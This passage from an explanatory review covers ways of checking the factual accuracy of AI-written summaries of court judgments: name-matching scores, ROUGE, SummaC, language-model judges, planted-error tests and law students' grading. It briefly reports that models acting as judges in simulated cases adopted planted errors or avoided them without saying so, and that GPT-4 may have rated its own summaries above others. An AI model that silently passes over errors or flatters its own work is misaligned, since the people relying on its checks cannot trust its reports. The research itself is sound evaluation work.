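A detail that appears in the judgment normally counts as correct even if the summary misplaces it. In the contempt case, where ChatGPT presented four lawyers as convicted appellants, the names "Vineet Kumar" and "Shyamala Pappu" match the judgment exactly. ChatGPT wrote the other two as "M K Ramamurthi" instead of "M. K. Ramamurthi" and "R Chari" instead of "A. S. R. Chari". A lenient program would accept all four names. A strict one would flag the last two for missing full stops and initials, but it would not detect the false claim that the lawyers were convicted.

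Bendahman and colleagues did not count misplaced details because such details are hard to identify. Software that recorded each person's role might catch some of them. In *Named Entity Recognition in Indian court judgments*, Kalamkar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) trained a recogniser that labels people in Indian judgments as petitioners, respondents, judges, lawyers or witnesses. A program could use such labels to detect when a summary turns a lawyer into an appellant. However, Kalamkar and colleagues did not build their recogniser for that purpose, and it would have to label roles correctly in both the judgment and the summary.

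Wrong numbers can also match by accident. Suppose the summary of the invented case gave the date of the contract as 14 June 2016. The extract does not contain that date, but it does contain the numbers 14 and 2016, so a program that splits dates would accept it.

Numbered paragraphs make accidental matches more likely. A judgment with 120 numbered paragraphs contains every whole number from 1 to 120. Unless the program removes the paragraph numbers first, it will accept any wrong day of the month and many wrong section numbers.

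Software that checks a summary's names against the judgment can miss errors in names made of several parts. Datta, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization*, found a summary that mentioned "the Supreme Court of Bombay", which does not exist. If the software reads this as two names, "Supreme Court" and "Bombay", it may find both in the judgment and not count the error.

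Leaving out details doesn't lower either score, because both start from what is in the summary. A summary that names one party correctly and leaves out everyone else has a perfect NEPrec.

Bendahman and colleagues counted in the other direction, measuring the share of the source's names and laws that appear in the summary. The experts' own summaries included only 9% of them, while T5's included 18%. A good summary leaves out most details, so a low share is not a fault in itself. The count also does not distinguish between omitting a barrister's name and omitting a condition on a debt.

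### Correct details that do not match

Deroy and colleagues do not report how many of the unmatched names and numbers were real errors. Some were probably correct but written differently. One of their judgments gives a judge's name as "Aiyar, N. Chandrasekhara". A summary that called him "N. Chandrasekhara Aiyar" would be right, but an exact comparison would count the name as unmatched.

Sums and dates have even more forms. A judgment may have "US $2.5m" where the summary has "$2,500,000", or "14 March 2019" where the summary has "14/3/2019". Indian judgments often group digits as in Rs 1,50,000, which a model may rewrite as Rs 150,000. A correctly calculated figure, such as the 10% deposit in the invented case, will not match the judgment either. A carefully written program can convert the common formats before comparing them, but calculated figures would still need a separate check.

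Correct information that a summary adds from outside the source also causes false alarms. In the French legal news, 28% of the names and laws in the experts' summaries were absent from the article, and 36% of the summaries contained at least one such item. By this measure the experts would score 0.72, about the same as Legal-LED on the Indian judgments. Bendahman and colleagues found that the expert had also added 20% to 30% of the models' unmatched items, depending on the model. These items were at least relevant, although a model can still use a relevant law wrongly.

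The share may be much smaller for judgments. Steffes and colleagues also treated a legal reference in a German summary as correct only if it was in the text the model had received. They accept that this rule could reject a correct citation of a related case, but believe this happened very rarely, if at all. They don't report a count of such rejections, and their models did invent citations.

Checking whether an added detail is true requires outside knowledge, some of which a language model can supply. Cao and colleagues found that about half of the outside details in their news summaries were true, and they developed a method for separating the true ones from the false. A language model estimates how probable a name is in its sentence, first without the source and then with it. A second program uses the two probabilities to classify the name as true or false. The method did better than two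 earlier ones on news, but it may work less well on judgments, because a model is much less likely to have learned about a minor party in a county court case than about a prime minister.

Finally, the software can fail to recognise a name. If it misses a name in the summary, that name is not counted, whether right or wrong. If it finds the name in the summary but misses it in the judgment, a correct name counts as unmatched. This second error is less likely for the main parties, whose names usually occur many times in the judgment, than for a witness mentioned once.

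Researchers usually rate such software by its F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names that the software finds. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) gives an F1 of 85.43% for one of spaCy's standard English models, apparently on general text rather than judgments. Deroy and colleagues do not say which spaCy model they used.

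Training a recogniser on judgments helps. The one that Kalamkar and colleagues trained on Indian judgments had an F1 of 91.1%, and many of its mistakes were in where a name begins or ends. For the names of earlier cases, which averaged 62 characters, the F1 was 80.1% if every character had to be right and 96.2% if a partial overlap was enough. For example, the recogniser left out "Mr" from "Mr Amit Kumar Vs State of Maharashtra", which people had marked as the name of a case. A small difference like this could lead a program that compares a summary with a judgment to treat one case as two.

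NEPrec is therefore more useful for finding names to check than for measuring how many are wrong. A person can look up one or two unmatched names per summary in a few minutes, but even a summary with a perfect score should be read before it is used.

### Why ROUGE barely notices a wrong digit

ROUGE, the most common measure of summary quality, is even less sensitive to wrong details. It compares the model's summary with a reference summary, not with the judgment. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two summaries share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share.

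Suppose the correct sentence about Mr Okafor is the reference, and a model writes the same sentence with £45,000 instead of £42,000. The sentence has 42 words and 41 pairs. One wrong word leaves a ROUGE-1 of 41/42, or 0.98. It also breaks two pairs, which leaves a ROUGE-2 of 39/41, or 0.95. Now suppose the model gets the sum right but writes "rejected" instead of "dismissed". That also changes one word and two pairs, so the harmless synonym lowers both scores as much as the £3,000 error does.

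In a full summary, one wrong number has almost no effect on the score. The reference summaries for the 100 Indian judgments averaged 932 words, and at that length one wrong number would lower ROUGE-2 by about 0.002 at most. Often it would not lower the score at all, because a wrong sum scores the same as the right one if the reference does not mention that sum, and only about a fifth of the word pairs in ChatGPT's summaries were in the reference.

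A less accurate model can score higher on ROUGE. On the Indian judgments, ChatGPT had a higher ROUGE-2 than GPT-4 Turbo (0.186 against 0.174), though fewer of its names matched. Deroy and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 Turbo's shorter summaries, which had less room to repeat the words of the reference.

The French results are more extreme. A model called Bert2Bert had the best ROUGE scores of the four, but 61% of the names and laws in its summaries were not in the article. In one summary it dated a law of 8 January 1993 to 18 January 1992.

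BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling, has a similar weakness. On the Indian judgments, Legal-LED scored 0.590 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.618, a small gap given that their NEPrec scores were 0.719 and 0.942. Steffes and colleagues note that neither ROUGE nor BERTScore measures whether a summary is correct.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 study by Datta and colleagues is the most recent one here to use NEPrec on judgments, but it tested older models. On a test set of 468 Indian judgments, a version of T5 scored 65.3 out of 100 and a version of Gemma 2, a small Google model with two billion parameters, scored 47.0. The researchers had trained both on other judgments and their summaries. GPT-4 scored 76.4, but they tested it on only 50 of the judgments because of the cost.

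The GPT-4 result is puzzling because GPT-4 Turbo scored the equivalent of 94.2 on Indian judgments of similar length two years earlier, in a study that shares an author with this one. The models, judgments and prompts differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. A different version of spaCy or a stricter matching rule could also be responsible. Datta and colleagues warn that the score depends on how well the software recognises names. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable unless the researchers used the same software and rules.

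None of these studies reports NEPrec or NumPrec for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Current models are much more capable and can read the whole judgment, so they probably score higher than GPT-4 Turbo, but how much higher is unknown. Above about 95%, the score may depend more on spelling variants and correct details that are not in the judgment than on the model's mistakes.

Some newer research uses a language model as the checker instead of matching words. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, the checker receives a financial text, a list of its key facts and a summary. It has separate categories for wrong numbers and for "entity swaps", in which the summary attributes a fact to the wrong person or company. NEPrec cannot detect entity swaps. The researchers run the check twice with GPT-4.1 and count an error if either run finds one. This should catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

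*CanLegalRAGBench* allows a very rough estimate of how common such swaps are in answers about Canadian cases. It estimates that at least 8% of the claims in the answers were genuinely unsupported. Of the 25 claims examined by hand, about 15 were real errors, including the two swaps described earlier. If that proportion holds for all the unsupported claims, swaps make up about 1% of all claims. This estimate rests on two examples and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The rate may also differ for summaries, which normally draw on one document, whereas these answers drew on several.

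## Automatic checks of whether a sentence follows from the judgment

Suppose a summary of the invented case says, "The judge ordered Mr Ellery to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000." Mr Ellery was Mrs Marsh's barrister, and it was Mr Okafor who had to pay. Searching the judgment for the names and the sum would not reveal this misplaced detail, so a program has to compare what the sentences mean.

### Entailment models and SummaC

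An entailment model is a neural network that reads two passages and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It learns this from large sets of sentence pairs that people have labelled. Early attempts to check summaries this way failed. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) reported in *SummaC* that one attempt was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They attributed the failure to the length of the input, because the models had learned from single sentences but researchers were giving them whole documents. In their example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a three-sentence summary followed from a short article, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence.

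SummaC therefore compares one sentence with one sentence. It splits the judgment and the summary into sentences, and an entailment model scores every possible pair. For each summary sentence, SummaC keeps only the highest score, which comes from the judgment sentence that supports it best. It then averages these over the summary. If $E_{ij}$ is the probability that summary sentence $j$ follows from judgment sentence $i$, and the summary has $N$ sentences, then:

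$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

The table applies this to a right and a wrong version of the sentence about the £42,000. The probabilities are made up, but a good entailment model should produce similar ones.

| Sentence in the extract | "... ordered Mr Okafor to pay ..." | "... ordered Mr Ellery to pay ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Tom Ellery appeared for the respondent, Mrs Helen Marsh. | 0.01 | 0.03 |
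| The judge ordered Mr Okafor to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000, falling to £23,500 if ... | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| We dismiss the appeal. | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.96 | 0.10 |

A score of 0.10 should be low enough for someone to check the sentence. The score for the whole summary is much less useful because it is an average. In a summary of 30 sentences where the other 29 score 0.95, the mistake about Mr Ellery lowers the average only from 0.95 to 0.92.

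A real model may also miss the mistake, because the wrong sentence shares nearly all its words with the true one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a test of an entailment model on answers that language models had written from supplied passages. People had marked the errors in these answers. The median score was 0.986 for claims with a marked error and 0.995 for claims without one.

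A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of only the highest. It sorts the scores into 50 bands and gives each band a weight learned from 10,000 news summaries, some sound and some deliberately corrupted.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions of SummaC on six collections of news summaries that people had checked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of sound summaries a program accepts and the share of faulty ones it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The simple version scored 72.1% and the second 74.4%, while a program that used spaCy to find unmatched names scored only 56.8%. The summaries contained many kinds of error besides wrong names, and none of the documents was a judgment. The test also treated true information as an error if it wasn't in the source document.

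### Questions, claim checkers and language-model judges

A question-based check turns the summary into questions and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the judgment. The sentence about Mr Ellery might produce the question "Who had to pay Mrs Marsh £42,000?" The answer would be "Mr Ellery" from the summary and "Mr Okafor" from the judgment, so the check would report a mismatch.

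Some programs also draw questions from the judgment. The question "By when did Mr Okafor have to return the deposit?" would expose a summary that leaves out the deadline. SummaC cannot detect this omission because it examines only what is in the summary. But questions about the barristers or the price of the workshop would expose harmless omissions too. QuestEval, which uses questions from both the summary and the judgment, reached 69.4% in the tests by Laban and colleagues. It was also slow, checking about 23 news articles a minute compared with more than 430 for SummaC.

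A claim checker is a smaller model that predicts whether a passage supports a given sentence. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) describes one such model, MiniCheck, as almost matching GPT-4's accuracy at a fraction of the cost. Its seven-billion-parameter version can take in about 32,000 tokens, enough for most judgments.

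The fourth kind of check gives a general language model the judgment and the summary, with an instruction to look for errors. The model can also explain what it finds, but it needs the judgment to check against. Kumar and colleagues, who work at the company Hosho, tested three Google and Anthropic models on claims that people had already checked against source documents. The models' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% when they received only the claim, and 78% to 80% when they also received the source. The prices of the three models differed more than tenfold, but paying more did not make up for leaving out the source.

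Adding the headnote may make the check less precise. On news summaries, giving the model a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of flagged errors that are real) that came from providing the article. The model presumably began to treat harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

Asking for citations worked better. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the model found almost as many real errors as before. Many judgments already have numbered paragraphs, so this method would be easy to copy. Nearly three false complaints about a correct answer is still a lot, even when the complaints are combined from three runs, as they were here.

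### Why Legal-LED scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo

Deroy and colleagues also ran SummaC on the summaries they had checked for unmatched names and numbers. The results for the Indian judgments are hard to reconcile.

| Source of the summaries | SummaC | NEPrec |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-LED | 0.656 | 0.719 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole judgment | 0.596 | 0.942 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, extract of the judgment | 0.652 | 0.927 |
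| Legal-LED, further trained on Indian judgments | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Sentences copied from the judgment | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Legal-LED placed Indian cases in American courts, yet it scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on SummaC. The British judgments show the same conflict, with scores of 0.628 for Legal-LED and 0.586 for GPT-4 Turbo. Deroy and colleagues took the low SummaC scores as a sign that the summaries probably contained invented material, but they did not explain why the two measures disagree.

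One likely reason is that SummaC gives high scores to copied wording. A sentence always follows from itself, so copied summaries score 1.0. A model that copies most of its sentences and invents a few can therefore score higher than one that puts everything correctly in its own words. Suppose 25 of Legal-LED's 30 sentences stay close to the judgment and score 0.79 each, and the other five are invented and score zero. The average is 0.66, which is higher than the average for 30 correct but freely worded sentences that score 0.60 each. The five invented sentences lower NEPrec much more, because a single sentence about an invented American judge and court contains several names.

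The third row of the table fits this explanation. In that row, GPT-4 Turbo received only an extract of up to 1,500 words, made of sentences that another program had copied from the judgment. It had less to condense, so it probably kept closer to the original wording. Its SummaC score rose, although slightly fewer of its names matched. Deroy and colleagues did not measure how much Legal-LED copied, so this part of the explanation is untested.

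GPT-4 Turbo may also have combined more facts in each sentence, since it wrote shorter summaries than ChatGPT. The correct one-sentence summary of the invented case combines the contract, the order and the failed appeal, which are in three different paragraphs. No single sentence of the judgment supports all of that, so SummaC would probably give a correct summary a low score. Laban and colleagues foresaw this problem and tried comparing each summary sentence with two sentences of the article at a time. Balanced accuracy hardly changed (74.7% instead of 74.4%), but news summaries are short and may combine fewer facts per sentence.

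Mujahid and colleagues compared each sentence in summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments with the most similar sentences in the judgment, first alone and then with two neighbours on each side. With the neighbours included, SummaC scores rose only from 0.33 to 0.34 in one version and from 0.36 to 0.39 in the other, while scores from AlignScore, a different checker, rose from 0.36 to 0.64. A summary may also combine facts that are many pages apart, which neighbouring sentences would not capture.

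The dataset's own summaries, supplied as examples of what a summary should contain, scored far lower on SummaC than Legal-LED's. The scores are not directly comparable because the judgments and the procedure were different. Still, it seems unlikely that the dataset's summaries were less accurate than those of Legal-LED, which invents courts.

Mujahid and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how wording affects the checkers' scores. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in ways that should not affect the facts, such as paraphrasing them, shortening them or turning statements into equivalent negatives. The scores of all six checkers they tested changed. SummaC's scores changed mainly with shortening and negatives, and AlignScore's fell sharply on paraphrased legal summaries. An automatic check suggested that the rewritten summaries kept all the facts, but nobody read them to confirm this.

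In an extreme case of the same problem, Kumar and colleagues' checker, which combines many outputs from a small entailment model, flagged 96% of the faulty summaries in one test but also 92% of the correct ones. They attribute the false alarms to the model treating paraphrases as unsupported.

It is thus well established that rewording alone can lower such scores. It is unknown whether rewording explains the whole gap between Legal-LED and GPT-4 Turbo, because none of these researchers reworded the two models' summaries and rescored them. Deroy and colleagues also do not specify which version of SummaC they used. The name and number scores seem the better guide for choosing between the two models, since they agree with what the researchers found when they read Legal-LED's summaries.

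### Tests with planted errors

In a planted-error test, researchers change a detail in a correct text and measure whether a detector flags it. They know where the error is, and they use the unchanged texts to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm.

Older detectors were often also trained on such changes. FactCC, for instance, was trained on news summaries that a program had altered. In tests by Laban and colleagues, it scored 75.9% on the collection published with it, but averaged only 62.8% across all six collections. A detector that is good at finding one kind of artificial mistake can be poor at finding the mistakes that models make.

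The way researchers plant an error affects how hard it is to find. *InFi-Check* (2026) swaps the two numbers in a sentence about a shooting that killed 10 students and 2 teachers. Both numbers still appear in the source, so NumPrec would miss the swap. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) plants errors in the case citations of legal briefs. When it invents a citation, it changes every occurrence in the brief, so a detector cannot find the error just by comparing mentions.

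The most detailed recent results are for novels. *LongNovel* (2026) contains 600 test summaries of Chinese and English texts, half of them faulty. Language models created some of the faulty ones by altering names, numbers, dates, events or relationships in summaries written by people. Others contain mistakes that models had made on their own. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy in deciding whether each summary was sound, for source texts of four lengths.

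| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

The shortest texts are the most relevant to law, since the UK Supreme Court judgments in tests by Deroy and colleagues averaged about 19,000 tokens. Judging by its published scores, GPT-5.2 caught about 79% of the faulty summaries of the shortest texts and wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound ones. Results for the longer texts are less certain, because each of the two greatest lengths had only 100 summaries. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 65% to 82%.

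Wrong names in a summary of a judgment may be easier to detect than these figures suggest. Judgments usually state who did what, which novels often leave the reader to infer, and the figures combine all kinds of error. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also no longer the strongest models. However, the detectors mistook harmless rewording and missing minor details for errors, and this would happen with judgments too.

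MiniCheck's result is surprising because its scores had barely changed when Mujahid and colleagues reworded the legal summaries, except for the negatives, but a checker can be stable without being accurate. One that accepted every summary would never change its verdict and would be right half the time, as MiniCheck was on the shortest novels. MiniCheck was designed to check single sentences, so judging an entire summary may have disadvantaged it.

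Models detect errors much better when they are given the evidence than when they have to search for it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether citations of technical standards were out of date. When they received the relevant line of a correct record, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude each caught all 48 outdated citations, and the smaller Gemma caught 47. With the record, GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged none of the 48 citations of standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, down from 8 without it. Looking up a standard is simpler than checking a sentence about a lawsuit, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty with long documents is finding the right passage.

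Kumar and colleagues tested this more directly by giving a model only the three source sentences nearest to each claim. These made up 11% of the source, and the model still found 98% as many errors as with the full text. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Three source sentences would probably be enough to check the claim about Mr Ellery, as they should include the order to pay and the sentence that identifies him as counsel.

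Two tests from 2026 use legal material. In *TriBench-Ko*, some models weaker than GPT-5.4 accept even serious fabrications. For example, the model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Korean Supreme Court upheld an appeal court's reasoning, when the Supreme Court had rejected that reasoning and sent the case back. The summary sounded plausible because it used ideas that do occur in such cases.

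The other test, *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), had eight models act as judges in simulated court cases where counsel's material contained a planted error. The models, which also had the correct record, adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). But they explicitly corrected it in 9% of rulings, or 25% when the instructions spelled out their duty to do so. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 53% without that instruction and 84% with it. A model that avoids an error may therefore not report it, so anyone using a model to check summaries should explicitly ask for every discrepancy.

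Some models may also have avoided the error by relying on details of the real case memorized in training instead of checking the record. Testing on recent cases reduces this problem. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) introduces PARCEL, a set of true and false legal claims built from New York Court of Appeals decisions of 2024 and 2025, which older models cannot have seen.

### How often current models add unsupported content

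None of these studies measures how often a leading model of late 2026 adds unsupported content when it summarises a judgment. The closest legal figure comes from *CanLegalRAGBench*, which estimates that at least 8% of the claims in answers about Canadian cases were unsupported. Outside law, Kumar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, answer short questions. It got 44.6% right from memory and 94.8% right when it had all the necessary text. Even with the text, about one answer in 20 was wrong, and a summary of a judgment contains many more details than a short answer.

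Error rates from different tests are not comparable, because the tests count different things and trust different checkers.

| Test | What counts as an error | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| The six news collections in *SummaC* | Content that the article does not support, even if true | People, usually several per summary |
| *LongNovel* | A summary that scores below 3 out of 5 for consistency | Language models that planted or judged the errors, with corrections by people |
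| *CanLegalRAGBench* | A claim that the retrieved cases do not support | An automatic checker, with 25 flagged claims examined by hand |

A summary with one wrong date might fail the first test and pass the second, where a score of 3 is good enough.

The checker's own mistakes can matter even more than the definition. Suppose a share $r$ of a model's summaries contain an error, and the checker catches a share $s$ of those but also flags a share $f$ of the sound ones. The share it flags in total is:

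$$\text{flagged} = r \, s + (1 - r) \, f$$

At the rates implied for GPT-5.2 on the shortest novels, a checker would flag 79% of faulty summaries and 21% of correct ones. If 5% of a model's summaries contained an error, the checker would flag 24% of them all, and only about one in six of those flagged would be faulty. If a better model made errors in 1% of its summaries, the checker would still flag 22%, so a fivefold difference in error rates would change the share flagged by only about two percentage points.

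If $s$ and $f$ are known, one can solve the equation for $r$, the true rate. But small mistakes in $f$ can change the result considerably. In the example with 5%, assuming a false alarm rate of 18% instead of 21% would give an estimate of almost 10%. Anyone who publishes an error rate from an automatic checker therefore needs people to read a sample of both flagged and unflagged summaries from the same kind of document.

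## What lawyers and law students found when they graded summaries

Few researchers have asked people with legal training to check machine summaries, largely because lawyers' time is expensive. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found that 20% of studies in the field included any human evaluation and that only 9% of those used legal experts. The samples never exceeded 50.

The grading by Heddaya and colleagues is the most useful of these for counting errors. They paid second- and third-year law students to read US Supreme Court opinions from the researchers' collection, each followed by five unlabelled summaries. People had written three: the official syllabus, one from the free website Oyez and one from Westlaw, a commercial legal database. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the fourth. The fifth came from Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on 5,455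 opinions and their syllabuses.

The students ranked the five summaries on four qualities: including what is relevant, leaving out what is not, clarity and legal style. They also flagged any false facts they found. They completed 57 readings of 33 different opinions.

### Errors in summaries of US Supreme Court opinions

Students reported at least one factual error in roughly 20% of the Mistral summaries, and ten errors in total. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because 20% of 57 summaries is about 11, which would mean at least 11 errors. The main text describes students counting the false facts, but the question in an appendix is yes-or-no. If ten of the 57 readings produced a "yes", the share would be 18%, which the researchers could have rounded to 20%. Ten would then be the number of readings with a reported error, and the number of separate errors could be higher or lower.

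Heddaya and colleagues also describe GPT-4 differently in two places. In the introduction, they write that its summaries often surpass the human-written ones except in factual accuracy. In the results, they describe its accuracy as on a par with the syllabuses and Oyez. Both can be true if GPT-4 was about as accurate as the human writers but no better. The researchers print an exact total only for Mistral and show the others in a chart. All the totals are so small that a gap of one or two errors between GPT-4 and the syllabuses would mean little.

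GPT-4's summaries averaged 321 words, while the syllabuses averaged 750. If both had the same number of errors per summary, GPT-4 made more than twice as many errors per word.

On the other qualities, students most often preferred GPT-4, especially for clarity. The official syllabuses did no better than the model summaries on any of the four rankings, and Westlaw's summaries were below average on three. The study could reliably detect only differences of about half a rank or more.

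The researchers then compared the summaries that students had flagged with the opinions. The table gives their four examples from Mistral.

| Mistral's summary | The opinion |
|---|---|
| Cites "Sherbert v. Velelline, 416 U. S. 456" | Cites Sherbert v. Verner, 374 U.S. 398 |
| A man was held incommunicado for five or seven days after signing a statement | He testified that this lasted until five or seven days after his arrest |
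| A law school applicant was "a Negro" | The opinion strongly implies that he was white |
| A federal trial court held the Texas death penalty scheme unconstitutional and ruled for the prisoner | The court rejected every one of his arguments |

"Velelline" is an unsupported detail that a search of the opinion would immediately expose. The "five or seven days" is a misplaced detail, because the number is right but is counted from the wrong event. The last mistake is the most serious, since it reports a prisoner's defeat as a victory.

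A setting that discourages repeated words may have caused some of Mistral's errors. In about 10% of its attempts across the whole test, the model kept generating text until it hit the length limit, and the researchers reran it with this setting. A summary has to repeat names, so the setting could push the model away from the correct name. Heddaya and colleagues do not report whether the flagged summaries came from these reruns.

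Neither of the two GPT-4 examples involves a wrong name, date or figure. In one, the summary states that the Court rejected a state's interest in preserving the flag as a symbol, but the Court had assumed for the sake of argument that the interest was valid. The other summary describes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a body that oversees the audits of public companies. The researchers count this as an error because the opinion describes much wider powers over accounting firms. The summary's description seems incomplete rather than false, and another reader might well have accepted it.

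### Why the automatic scores preferred Mistral

Mistral made the most errors but had the best ROUGE scores. In ROUGE-2, precision is the share of the summary's word pairs that also occur in the syllabus, and recall is the share of the syllabus's word pairs that also occur in the summary. The table shows both, with the combined score, for the 622 opinions in the automatic test (156 for Westlaw).

| Summary | Average length in words | Precision | Recall | Combined |
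|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, further trained | 447 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 31.1 | 15.5 | 19.2 |
| Oyez | 332 | 28.5 | 15.0 | 18.1 |
| Westlaw | 142 | 32.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |

Precision hardly varies, and GPT-4's is slightly higher than Mistral's. Mistral leads only because of its higher recall, which tracks summary length almost exactly. Mistral had learned the usual length and phrasing of a syllabus from thousands of examples, so it reproduced more of the reference. A wrong case name such as "Sherbert v. Velelline" barely lowers the score of a 447-word summary.

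A simpler count would have given some warning of Mistral's errors. Heddaya and colleagues measured the share of distinct words in each summary that do not occur in the opinion. Mistral's summaries had the highest share, 41.7%, even though the syllabuses it was trained on had the lowest. The researchers suggest that this may be related to Mistral's errors. The count cannot prove this, because summaries from Oyez, which rewrites opinions for the general public, reached 37.9% with far fewer reported errors.

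For each opinion, the researchers also ranked the summaries by each automatic score and compared that ranking with the students'. They measured agreement as a correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. One of the scores was G-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades a summary according to written instructions. The researchers tried it with its usual questions and with questions adapted from the ones the students answered.

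| Automatic score | Includes what is relevant | Leaves out what is not | Clarity | Legal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence) | 0.57 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| G-Eval, factual consistency | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| G-Eval, the question matching each column | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

ROUGE scores were a fair guide to whether a summary covered the case, but they tended to be higher for summaries with irrelevant material. They were useless for judging clarity, where the GPT-4-based grader did somewhat better. No automatic score predicted all four rankings well.

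The researchers do not report a correlation with the number of errors. The nearest evidence is the average G-Eval score for factual consistency on the 33 graded cases. Mistral's summaries scored lowest, at 3.1 out of 5, and the students also found them the least accurate. GPT-4, which did the scoring, gave the official syllabuses 4.1 and its own summaries 4.4, perhaps because models tend to give higher scores to text like their own.

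### Scores from Indian law students

Deroy and colleagues asked three senior law students to grade summaries of 25 Indian and 25 British judgments. The students didn't know which system had written each summary. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for factuality, or how accurately it reflected the judgment, and for three other qualities. Each figure in the table is the average of 75 scores. When ChatGPT was given the judgments in short pieces, the prompts differed slightly between the two countries.

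| System | Factuality, India | Coherence, India | Factuality, UK | Coherence, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, long pieces | 4.20 | 3.89 | 4.06 | 3.67 |
| Legal-LED (India) or Legal-Pegasus (UK), further trained | 3.85 | 3.61 | 3.90 | 3.44 |
| CaseSummarizer, which copies sentences | 3.64 | 3.52 | 3.62 | 3.13 |
| Davinci | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.73 | 3.22 |
| ChatGPT, short pieces | 3.46 | 3.26 | 3.68 | 3.26 |

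ChatGPT did much better with long pieces of the judgment than with short ones, which agrees with the counts of unmatched names and numbers. But the students gave its summaries made from long pieces the lowest scores for informativeness on both sets of judgments, so it may also have had fewer chances to make mistakes.

CaseSummarizer cannot invent a name, yet the students scored it well below ChatGPT with long pieces for factuality and put it last on the British judgments. They may have noticed copied sentences that mislead out of context, or let their general impression of a summary's quality influence its factuality score. On the Indian judgments, the five systems rank in the same order for factuality as for coherence, and on the British ones only two adjacent systems swap places. Some systems may be better at both, but a disjointed summary may also look less accurate than it is.

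It would be more worrying if graders scored a summary with a wrong date too highly because it was fluent. The further-trained Legal-LED came second for factuality on the Indian judgments, although only 82.7% of the names in its summaries matched the judgment, the lowest share of any system in the table. For numbers, the share was 97.6%.

The students also agreed least about factuality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 for factuality and between 0.54 and 0.65 for the other three qualities. A date is either in the judgment or not, but a reader who misses a wrong date will give a higher score than one who spots it. The instructions also did not specify how many points to deduct for an error.

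The students did not grade GPT-4 Turbo on judgments. On US government reports, its factuality score was 3.89, the best of five systems.

Datta and colleagues had one law graduate with two years of professional experience grade 40 summaries of ten Indian judgments. Two versions of the small Gemma 2 model wrote half of the summaries in English, and two versions of the multilingual model mT5 wrote the other half in Hindi. One version of each model had received extra training on legal texts. The versions with extra training had higher average scores for factual consistency, 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.5 in English and 4.2 compared with 3.8 in Hindi. With only ten judgments and one grader, these differences could be chance. The grader also found that the Hindi model without the extra training had mentioned the Supreme Court when the judgment did not.

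These English scores are hard to reconcile with the automatic ones. On the full test set, fewer than half of the names in Gemma's summaries matched the judgment. Yet the expert gave both versions a perfect 5.0 for fluency, and the criteria for that score included spelling errors in names. Either the expert overlooked many wrong names, or most of the unmatched names were not misspellings. The second seems more likely, since even GPT-4 had a surprisingly low NEPrec in that study.

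### Summaries for readers without legal training

*Conditional Abstractive Summarization of Court Decisions for Laymen* (Salaün, Troussel and colleagues, 2022) studied very short summaries for JusticeBot, a website that explains Quebec housing law to tenants and landlords. The summaries need to be accurate because 80.5% of users read the summary without opening the decision.

Two law graduate students and a language-technology specialist, all co-authors of the study, graded 48 summaries of housing decisions on a four-point scale. A version of BARThez, a French model, had written the summaries. They scored 3.6 to 3.7 for grammar, readability and style, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for content. One summary attributed a rule about the language of a notice to article 1943 of the Civil Code. The article exists and was relevant, but it doesn't cover language, and the court had decided that point itself.

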